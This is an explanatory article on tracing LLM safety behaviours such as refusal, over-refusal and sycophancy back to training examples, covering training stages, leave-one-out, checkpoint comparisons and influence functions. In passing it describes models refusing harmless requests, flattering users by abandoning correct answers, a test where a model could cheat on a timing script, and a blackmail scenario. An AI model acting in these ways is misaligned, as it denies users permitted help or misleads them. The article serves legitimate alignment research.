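# Tracing which training examples shape a language model's safety behaviour when their influence changes during training

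## How language models are trained and which behaviours are to be traced

Training data attribution is the practice of estimating how much particular training examples contributed to something a trained model does. Here the models are large language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text and can therefore answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. If such a model declines to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, an attribution method should identify the examples, out of perhaps millions, that taught it to decline. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing attribution methods, tests them on selecting useful training data, finding toxic examples and matching factual statements to the text that supports them. Safety behaviour is harder to trace than a fact such as a date or a name, because a habit of refusing often has no single source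 document.

### Loss, gradient and checkpoint

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is near zero when the probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far.

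Suppose the training text is "The kettle is hot", and after the first three words the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.20. The loss on that word is 1.61. One of the model's weights has a gradient of −0.5, meaning that a small increase in the weight lowers the loss by half that amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises the weight by 0.05, the loss drops to about 1.58 and the probability of "hot" rises to about 0.205. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same sentence would move the weight a tenth as far. The weight also affects other predictions, so the step slightly changes what the model would write about coffee, or about a request it ought to refuse, and attribution methods try to measure that side effect.

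In practice, each training step combines many examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and reports about 4 million tokens per step for the version with 7 billion weights. At that rate, the first stage alone takes well over a million steps. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first 2,000 steps and then falls to a tenth of that peak. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

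### From raw text to a chat model

Developers train a chat model in stages, and both the data and the objective change from one stage to the next. Two publicly documented pipelines serve as examples here. OLMo 3 covers every stage, starting from raw text. Tülu 3, an earlier project from the same institute, starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained on raw text, and adds the later stages. The paper *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents those later stages in detail.

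| Stage | One training example | OLMo 3 Think, 7B | Tülu 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A document | 3.87 billion documents (5.93 trillion tokens) | Meta's data, not public |
| Mid-training | A document, often a worked problem or a question with its answer | 236 million documents (100 billion tokens) | Meta's data, not public |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt and a response to imitate | 2,268,468 | 939,344 |
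| Preference training | A prompt with a chosen and a rejected response | 200,000 | 271,409 |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and a way of scoring answers | 104,869 | 29,946 |

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in whatever text the developer can gather and clean. About three quarters of the OLMo 3 mix is web pages, and most of the rest is academic papers. The result is a base model, which continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

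Mid-training keeps the same objective and switches to a smaller, more carefully selected collection. For OLMo 3 that means a good deal of mathematics and code, and also instruction data, including a sample of the very examples on which Tülu 3 learned to follow instructions. Refusals make up part of that Tülu set, so OLMo 3 had probably read refusals before the stage that officially teaches them. (A further short stage trains the model on long documents, with two thirds of its tokens drawn from the mid-training mix again.)

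Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to respond to prompts. It uses the same loss as before, usually computed only on the response. Most of the refusals that a researcher might hope to trace are in the SFT data. Safety and non-compliance prompts make up roughly 12% of the Tülu 3 mix and 4% of the OLMo 3 Think mix. Other models generated many of the responses. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated the responses to OLMo 3 Think's safety prompts, so a successful trace may well lead to a text whose wording nobody at the institute chose.

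Each example in preference training is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or another model may judge the responses. For Tülu 3, Lambert's team had four models answer each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for safety. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the lower-rated answers.

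There are two common ways to train on such pairs. In the older one, the developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Both pipelines in the table used DPO.

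A model learns from a preference pair through the contrast between its two responses. OLMo 3's developers took every chosen response in the Think preference set from a strong model and every rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, with no judge comparing the two. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development model on the chosen responses alone, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. A method that scored the pairs by their chosen responses alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

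In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating given ones, and a scoring rule rewards some of them. For Tülu 3, a program checks a mathematical result or a formatting constraint and gives 10 points or none. OLMo 3 adds a judge model for open-ended chat. The prompts are fixed data, as in the other stages, but the model generates the answers used to update its weights as it trains, and a later version of the model would have generated different ones.

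### Refusal, compliance and sycophancy

A refusal is a response that declines a request, such as a request to forge a doctor's note. Researchers measure a model's refusal rate by giving it a fixed set of harmful prompts and having a second language model label each response. Models also decline for reasons that have little to do with harm. The non-compliance data in Tülu 3 include unanswerable questions, requests that the model lacks the means to carry out, and questions that treat it as a person, such as one about its childhood. Anyone who traces refusal has to decide which kinds to count, since the training examples behind each kind are likely to differ.

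Harmful compliance is the opposite failure, where the model writes the doctor's note. Researchers usually measure it as the share of harmful prompts the model complies with, using the same sort of prompt set. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because some responses are garbled or evasive.

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process might receive a warning about violence. The prompt set for measuring over-refusal consists of harmless questions that contain alarming words, so a high refusal rate is bad. Training examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Lambert and colleagues found that contrastive prompts, which are harmless but resemble requests the model should decline, helped keep their models from refusing safe requests.

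Researchers now often use refusal to test attribution methods. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) explains that refusal suits this purpose because it matters for safety, small amounts of fine-tuning data can shift it substantially, and earlier work had linked it to a fairly simple direction in a model's internal activations that researchers can use to switch it on or off.

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe, at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A model correctly answers that seven times eight is 56, the user says "I think it's 54", and the model apologises and agrees. That is one version. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measure three:

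- The first test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question under pushback, which escalates from plain disagreement to an invented justification and a citation.
- In the second, users describe themselves and their convictions, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's own view.
- The third covers personal advice, including posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. A judge model checks whether the response merely validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

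The finished OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights scores 67.9%, 93.5% and 86.8% on these three tests. The scores are not comparable (the second test offers only two options, so random guessing would score about half), and there is no reason to assume that the same training examples account for all three. All three scores also depend on the verdicts of judge models, so the judges' mistakes affect what a researcher then tries to trace.

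### Why trace a behaviour, and why with open models

The most practical reason to trace a behaviour to its training examples is to repair a dataset. A developer whose model refuses too much wants to know which few hundred examples to rewrite. Developers routinely do a crude version of this by leaving out a whole dataset and comparing the results. When Lambert's team left the safety data out of SFT, the 8B model's average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. Leaving out WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations between users and chatbots, raised the safety average to 95.2. Such comparisons don't help when the responsible examples are scattered, and even a small number can matter. Jiao and colleagues found that mixing fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 benign ones made models behave unsafely more often.

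Outsiders may want to audit a developer. Yang's team point out that responsibility looks different if a model flatters because of preferences people expressed in comparisons than if it flatters because of data the developer selected. There is also scientific interest in how training generalises beyond its examples. The safety score of the larger OLMo 3 Think model rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when its developers extended reinforcement learning, although the prompts for that stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. The dataset labels do not show what in that training changed the model's behaviour on harmful requests.

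Tracing a behaviour to training examples requires the training data, and preferably the checkpoints. Many developers publish only a model's final weights. Lambert and colleagues report that in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had public data from their later training stages. Most of the evidence therefore comes from fully open pipelines. The OLMo 2 release, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), includes the weights, the full training data, the code, the logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and OLMo 3 follows the same policy. Tülu 3 comes with its data and a checkpoint after each of its stages but, as Yang and colleagues note, the pretraining corpus of its Llama base is unavailable, so a behaviour already present in the base model cannot be traced to the examples that produced it.

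The computing required also limits which training stages researchers can study. Pretraining and the other base-model stages took about 47 of the 56 days that the institute spent on the first large OLMo 3 Think model, with up to 1,024 processors. SFT for the 8B Tülu model took six hours on 32 processors. An academic group can repeat a run of that size with some examples removed, which helps explain why so much work on tracing concentrates on the later stages. The same limit means that the evidence comes from fairly small models, and researchers can only infer whether it applies to the strongest commercial systems.

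### The problem of timing

Jiao and colleagues define an attribution method as a function that takes the training examples, a set of reference examples that represent the behaviour, and one set of model weights, and returns a number for each training example. The weights usually come from the finished model, but the training examples acted on earlier versions of it. In Tülu 3, an SFT conversation changed a model that had not yet been trained on any preference pairs, in a stage whose peak learning rate was ten times that of the preference stage. Training passed over the SFT data twice, so the same conversation acted again thousands of steps later on different weights, and it also affected the weights from which every later step started. In OLMo 3 Think, no SFT example ever acted on the weights of the SFT checkpoint, because that checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs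 with different learning rates. A score from the final checkpoint estimates what an example would do to the model now, but the example's effect during training may have been larger, smaller or opposite in sign. Jiao and colleagues run their pretraining data-selection test from both an early and a late checkpoint because the data that benefit a model change as training goes on.

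## Stating the question and finding the training stage

### Several meanings of "caused"

Asking which examples caused a refusal means asking how the model would have behaved if it had been trained differently. The simplest change is to delete one example and train again from the start. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts. The example's leave-one-out influence is m for the model trained on all the data, minus m for the model trained without that example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to early work on outliers in linear regression, where a single bad point can tilt the fitted line. Leave-one-out influence requires no theory of how training works, and it is defined by a change that a developer can actually make to a dataset.

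Leave-one-out can underestimate the influence of examples that repeat one another. Suppose an SFT dataset contains two copies of a conversation in which the assistant refuses to forge a doctor's note, and nothing else like it. The trained model refuses such requests 90% of the time. If one copy is removed before training, the model still refuses 90% of the time because the other copy is enough, but if both are removed, the rate falls to 20%. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out influence of zero, even though the two together have an influence of 70 percentage points.

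*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) considers an idealised dataset in which one example is enough to teach each pattern. It proves that if every pattern has at least two examples, every example has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, so any ranking by that value is arbitrary. In a toy classifier in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the only point with a non-zero value was the one alone in its cluster. Real datasets have the same problem. Deleting any one of Tülu 3's roughly 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples is unlikely to change the refusal rate. Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over many possible subsets of the data, would instead split the credit between examples of the same pattern.

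Deleting a whole group of related examples avoids this problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of such a group is often much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects. Choosing the group is hard, because even 40 examples have about a trillion subsets.

A narrower change is to skip one occurrence of an example at one training step. For instance, the two occurrences of a Tülu 3 conversation during SFT may have had different effects. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues against treating leave-one-out as the gold standard here. Deleting an example from the whole run changes every later state of the model, so the final difference in loss is not the example's effect when the model trained on it. The effects at individual steps add up to the total change in loss, but an immediate effect may have disappeared by the end of training, when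 the developer measures the model.

At the other extreme, one can skip an entire training stage, such as preference training. This doesn't show which individual examples matter, but it narrows down where to look for them.

A preference pair can also be changed by swapping its labels, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Swapping changes the update more than deleting the pair does, and the gap widens as training goes on. In DPO, the weight of a pair's update depends on how far the model has already moved towards the chosen response, compared with the frozen copy. At the start the model has not moved, so the weight is 0.5. The swapped pair would have a weight of 0.5 in the opposite direction, so swapping changes the update by 1.0, twice as much as deleting. Once the model has learned the pair well, the weight may be down to 0.12, and the swapped pair's weight would be 0.88.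 Deleting the pair then changes the update by only 0.12, while swapping it still changes it by 1.0. A pair whose deletion has little effect can therefore still do real damage if its label is wrong.

For SFT data, the equivalent is to keep the prompt and replace the response. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, shows that replacing responses and deleting whole examples can lead to different conclusions about whether those examples caused a behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 3 SFT data. The resulting model often doubted that the year was really 2026 if Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not if they were OLMo's originals. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing just those Gemini responses with OLMo's removed the behaviour,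 but dropping the 734 prompts altogether had almost no effect.

### This run or the average run

Training twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because chance decides the order of the examples and, in pretraining, the starting weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any attribution method accordingly:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across runs

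A better method can reduce the first term, but the second remains because it doesn't depend on the data.

Suppose that deleting an example lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 points on average, and that repeated runs on identical data vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to bring the standard error down to half the size of the effect. They can reduce the number of runs by pairing them. To measure the effects of 50 individual examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 51 models for each of 50 random seeds, one on all the data and 50 that each left out a different example. Models with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, and deleting an example left its batch one item short, so later batches stayed the same. This still required 2,550 training runs, on a training set of 1,024 text passages.

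The alternative is to fix the seed and ask only about the model produced by that run. The variance term is then zero, so there is a definite answer to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom did this for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, fine-tuned on instruction data. They removed random 1% subsets and retrained, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual test losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. An auditor investigating a released model needs this kind of answer. A developer who plans to clean the dataset and retrain needs the average over seeds, because the next run will involve different random choices.

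Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the variation between runs as part of what attribution should explain. On their account, a dataset and a training procedure define a probability distribution over finished models, and each run draws one model from it. An example's distributional influence is the difference between the distribution of m with the example and the distribution of m without it. There are several ways to measure that difference:

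- The difference between the means is the ordinary average influence.
- The difference between the variances indicates whether the example makes training more or less repeatable.
- The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far the outcomes of one set of runs would have to move to match the other set. It also registers changes in the shape of the distribution.

A training example can make the outcome of training less predictable without changing the average. For instance, every run without the example might give a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests, while with it half of the runs give a model that refuses 80% and half give one that refuses all of them. The example's average influence is zero, but a developer who can do only one run would want to know about it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression task. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence,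 which was not the point with the largest effect on the mean, moved the mean only modestly but made the outcome much less certain. They also predicted that removing certain images of handwritten digits would reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this. All of these models are far smaller than a chat model.

The same paper defends leave-one-out against the criticism that attribution scores cannot predict it. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution only slightly, so the difference between two single runs is almost entirely noise, and even a perfect score would correlate poorly with it.

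### Turning a behaviour into a query

Most attribution methods need a differentiable measure, and a refusal rate isn't differentiable because it is a count of a judge's verdicts. Researchers therefore substitute a behaviour query, which is a set of prompts and responses that represent the behaviour. The simplest query is a harmful prompt paired with a suitable refusal, and the measure is the refusal's log-likelihood, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A training example has positive influence if training on it makes that refusal more likely.

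*Concept Influence* (2026) warns that using a single test example biases attribution towards training examples with similar wording and syntax. A refusal to forge a doctor's note contains words about doctors and notes, so the top of the ranking may well consist of harmless medical conversations. It helps to use a contrast as the query, namely the log-likelihood of the refusal minus the log-likelihood of a compliant answer to the same prompt, because much of what the two answers have in common cancels. *Steering by Influence* (2026) averages the gradients of many such contrasts, each with one prompt and two completions, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. It first scales the gradients to the same length so that no single contrast dominates. *Concept Influence* goes further by replacing the model's output with a direction in its internal activations that represents the concept.

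Differences in length can also distort the comparison. Suppose a refusal has 10 tokens, a compliant answer has 300, and every token in both has a log-probability of −0.5. The totals are −5 and −150, which strongly favours the refusal even though the average per token is the same. The compliant answer also contributes 30 times as many terms to the gradient, so examples that resemble its vocabulary and layout can dominate the ranking. Dividing each total by the number of tokens corrects for this. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence methods, reports results for both total and per-token scores.

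The prompts in a query set should vary in everything except the behaviour being traced, because attribution methods can match examples on shared style or wording instead. Opening every prompt with the same wording invites such matches. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares which examples different methods treat as neighbours of a test case. For mathematics and code, the neighbours often shared a prompting style or a way of breaking down problems. BM25, a standard keyword search, often matched recurring instructions and persona templates.

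Attribution also depends on the choice of loss. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented facts, so the documents responsible for each answer are known. Redundant documents and documents with misleadingly similar wording both made attribution worse. Replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds, which uses log(p/(1−p)) instead of log p, emphasised the tokens that carried the fact. On a separate fact-tracing benchmark, this change improved retraining test results for every method tried, by a factor of up to 4.9.

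A well-built query can still fail to represent what the model does when it writes freely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model trained with DPO on pairs that each contained a good refusal and one of the model's own harmful answers. The training metrics, which compare the likelihoods of the two fixed responses, became almost perfect, but the model refused 0 of 16 held-out harmful requests because its strong habit of complying still determined how its answers began. It is worth checking that a likelihood contrast rises and falls with the behaviour before attributing that contrast to training data.

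### Comparing checkpoints

Scoring millions of examples takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to first find out which training stage to search. The procedure is to test the checkpoints before and after each stage with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did this for the 7B OLMo 3 models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, using two sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of final answers that the judge, a Claude model, found unsafe.

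| Checkpoint | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The largest change by far comes with SFT. Preference training, which falls between the last two rows, raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The SFT data is therefore the place to start looking for the source of OLMo 3's refusals, and the preference pairs are the place to look for why the Instruct model lost some of them. The gap between the two branches is harder to interpret because their data and objectives both differ.

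*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also finds that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. Base checkpoints hardly ever refused, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably.

Checkpoints saved within a stage can narrow the search further. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed on 550 contested questions. When they fine-tuned the 3B Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Preference training on standard data then changed the model's opinions little, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. Training on pairs built to differ clearly in values did shift its opinions. A finding that "DPO has little effect" may therefore apply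 only to the pairs used. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at every checkpoint in much the same way.

The most discussed comparison of this kind comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), which tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through pretraining and SFT but no later stage. They scored much like the production models on tests covering over-refusal, unsafe answers to harmful prompts, ethical dilemmas, and a programming task in which the model could cheat on a timing script. The team also used judge models to assess responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The similarity surprised the team, which concluded that SFT is a good stage at which to intervene on Gemini's behaviour.

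The team said that the finding might not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini, and that many of the judges' positive verdicts on user prompts were probably false. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the result is little evidence of what that stage can do. Another objection was that the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Other readers asked whether the SFT data and settings exactly matched those of the production run, and how the models scored after pretraining alone. Without those scores, nobody can separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

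In its work on filtering, Google DeepMind traced Gemini's date confusion largely to the model that had written the SFT responses. The effects of reinforcement learning on an earlier model can therefore pass to a later one through its SFT data, and a comparison of training stages would attribute them to SFT.

Similar scores at the start and end of a pipeline can also hide changes that cancelled out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful, harmless and borderline requests. Relative to the SFT model, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. In the next stage, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%, which undid much of the change. Someone comparing only the SFT and released models would have seen a difference of a few per cent and might have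 concluded that the stages in between had little effect.

Plain prompts may not reveal a difference between training stages. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) placed examples of an assistant complying with harmless requests ahead of a harmful request. The SFT checkpoint of the 32B OLMo 3.1 model complied with the harmful request more often as the number of examples increased. After preference training with DPO, the number of examples made almost no difference. This training had separated refusal from general cooperativeness, which a test without such examples would not have revealed.

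### Estimating the effect of a whole stage

A before-and-after comparison measures what changed during a training stage. Working out how the finished model would differ without that stage also means accounting for the later stages, which would have started from different weights. The two quantities are the same only for the last stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect on the finished model without retraining. In its counterfactual, training skips every update in the chosen stage and carries out all the others as before.

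The estimator tracks how skipping each update would change the weights through the rest of the run. Suppose that one step raised a weight by 0.05. Without that step the weight would be 0.05 lower, and this gap changes the gradient at the next step, which in turn changes the gap. If the curvature of the loss shrinks the gap by 10% at each step, about 0.017 of it remains after ten steps. The estimator multiplies the gap left at the end of training by the gradient of the chosen measure to get the step's effect, then adds up these effects to estimate the stage's effect. In a real model the gap is a vector with an entry for every weight, and the calculation includes momentum and weight decay, two standard adjustments to the basic training step. The same final gap vector can be reused for any other measure.

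The main assumption is that skipping the stage would have left the model close enough to its actual path for the recorded curvature still to apply. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the total movement removed and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Late stages that change the model little are therefore much easier to assess than early ones, and the bound gives little assurance about estimates of the effect of skipping pretraining. The method also requires an accurate record of the training run, and it approximates the curvature because the full matrix would be far too large.

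The researchers tested the estimates by retraining models with stages skipped. On handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and true effects averaged 0.95. For a Gemma 3 language model fine-tuned in three stages to detect toxic comments, it was 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. On photographs of faces, it was only 0.55 for the earliest stage and rose to 0.84 for the last, as the error bound would suggest. These models are all classifiers, scored by the likelihood of a label. A pipeline that moves from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning changes its objective between stages, and skipping an earlier stage would also change the answers the model generates and trains on during reinforcement learning. The results are encouraging for fine-tuning in several rounds, but they give little evidence about such a pipeline.

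### What a comparison of stages can miss

The base model is a poor baseline because it may respond to a harmful question with more questions or with something unrelated. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the cue "Response:" to get their base models to answer reliably. In the table above, the judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so a rambling continuation counted as safe. The 61% of the OLMo 3 base model's SORRY-Bench answers that counted as safe therefore include both refusals and failures to answer, and the drop in unsafe answers from 39.0% to 3.0% understates how much SFT changed the model's behaviour.

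Later checkpoints can also look well behaved because they lack the ability to misbehave. Google DeepMind found that OLMo 3 after SFT did not blackmail anyone in a contrived test scenario, but its reasoning almost never showed that it had noticed the opportunity. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* for reading safety scores alongside measures of what the model can do. At a minimum, a comparison across stages should report refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

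A more serious problem is that an early training stage can contribute to a behaviour that appears only later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI systems affects how aligned a model is, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that this work did not test whether such effects persist after the largest models' reasoning training.

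Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took an early checkpoint of a 1B OLMo 2 model, after 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies on a further 500 million tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All six then went through identical SFT, after which their scores on the usual tests of refusal, instruction following and general ability were within about a point of each other.

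Both copies then received the same preference training on data aimed at helpfulness. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, a task far removed from safety, produced an even wider gap, with losses of 16.9 and 6.1 points. A checkpoint comparison would attribute the whole loss to the later stage in both cases, although the size of the loss depended on text used in training before SFT. When the researchers placed the same safety text before a window of web text instead of after it, most of the protection disappeared. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse.

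The effect depends on the dose. When the same 500 million tokens were added after 4 trillion, the protection shrank from about 9 points to 0.5. The effect could still matter for models trained at full scale, because developers use more than 500 million tokens. OLMo 3's mid-training collection amounts to 1.7% of its pretraining data, more than the 1% at which Lu and colleagues saw the strongest effect, although only a small part of that collection concerns safety.

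## Scoring preference pairs with gradients from one checkpoint

Comparing checkpoints may show that a model stopped refusing some requests during preference training, but finding the preference pairs responsible is harder. Tülu 3's preference stage has 271,409 pairs, too many to retrain the model once for each. Influence functions estimate the results of that retraining from gradients at a single checkpoint, usually the last. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how single data points affect a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

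### Deriving the influence function

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the derivation, which starts from a model that has finished training. The model's weights are θ, and R(θ) is the average loss over n training examples. Training has found θ*, the weights at which R is lowest. The gradient of R is zero at θ*, so the gradients of the individual examples' losses sum to zero.

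Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The model should then minimise R(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ), where ℓ is the loss on that example. The optimum moves by some small amount Δ, and at the new optimum the gradient is zero again:

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, the first term is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how the gradient for each weight changes as each weight moves. The second term is approximately εg, where g is the example's gradient at θ*. Solving for Δ gives:

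Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

Let f be the query measure, such as the log-likelihood of a refusal. It changes by its own gradient times the movement of the weights, so per unit of extra weight:

influence of z on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n. Many papers use the query's loss for f instead, which reverses the sign.

For instance, a model with one weight could be trained on four examples with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the value. The best weight is the mean, 4, and H is 1. The gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will move the weight by −6/4, to 2.5. Retraining on the other three gives 2. The estimated shift has the right direction but is too small, because the formula is accurate only for small changes to the data and this example is a quarter of it. With 1,000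 examples, the estimate would miss by about 0.1% of the true shift.

In the formula, the example's gradient describes which weights the example pushes on, and the query's gradient describes which weights the behaviour depends on. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. The same push moves the weights much further in a direction where the loss is flat than in one where it is steeply curved, because the other examples counteract it less.

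The curvature in a flat direction is zero, which has no inverse. Negative curvature, which is common in neural networks, reverses the predicted movement. Researchers therefore usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, a related matrix that cannot have negative curvature, and add a constant λ, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction. The table shows how far a gradient of size 1 moves the weights in each of two directions.

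| Damping λ | Steep direction (curvature 10) | Flat direction (curvature 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.001 |

Without damping, the flat direction dominates the score, and a small error in its curvature changes the score greatly. With very heavy damping, all directions count about the same and the curvature no longer matters. The choice of λ can therefore change which training examples rank highest.

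### How EK-FAC approximates the inverse

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods never store it in full. They compute (G + λI)⁻¹∇f once for each query, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. One such method, LiSSA, approximates (G + λI)⁻¹∇f through repeated small corrections, often thousands, each of which takes at least as much compute as a gradient.

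EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of the network instead. Most of a network's weights form matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The method works as follows:

1. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the curvature matrix.
2. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two lists, the layer's inputs and the error signal that comes back from its outputs. EK-FAC collects the average products of the inputs with one another in a matrix A, does the same for the error signals in a matrix S, and combines A and S to approximate the block. This treats inputs and error signals as independent.
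3. The eigenvectors of A and S define a set of axes. EK-FAC measures the average squared gradient along each axis and uses it as the curvature there. The older K-FAC method multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S instead, which is less accurate.
4. To apply the inverse, EK-FAC expresses the query gradient in these axes, divides each coordinate by the curvature plus λ, and converts the result back.

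A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full block would have about 280 trillion entries. A and S have about 17 million each. This saving allowed *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model they had been applied to before was an image model with 300 million. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to estimate how pretraining data influences a fine-tuned model.

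Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models. But their analysis assumes that the approximate axes are the true ones and counts only the error in the curvature along them.

Researchers who study fine-tuning often use DataInf, which needs less computation. They train the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and compute gradients only for the added weights. DataInf replaces the inverse of an average over training examples with an average of inverses, which reduces the calculation to dot products between gradients. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, it ran much faster than EK-FAC. Its worst-case error grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer.

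### Gradient similarity and LESS

The simplest option is to leave out the Hessian and score each example by the dot product of its gradient and the query's gradient, known as gradient similarity. If the model takes one plain training step on example z with learning rate η, the loss on the query changes by approximately −η times the dot product of the two loss gradients. Gradient similarity therefore estimates the effect of one more step on the example from the current weights, and it doesn't require the model to have reached an optimum. The influence function instead estimates where the weights would settle if training ran to completion with the example reweighted.

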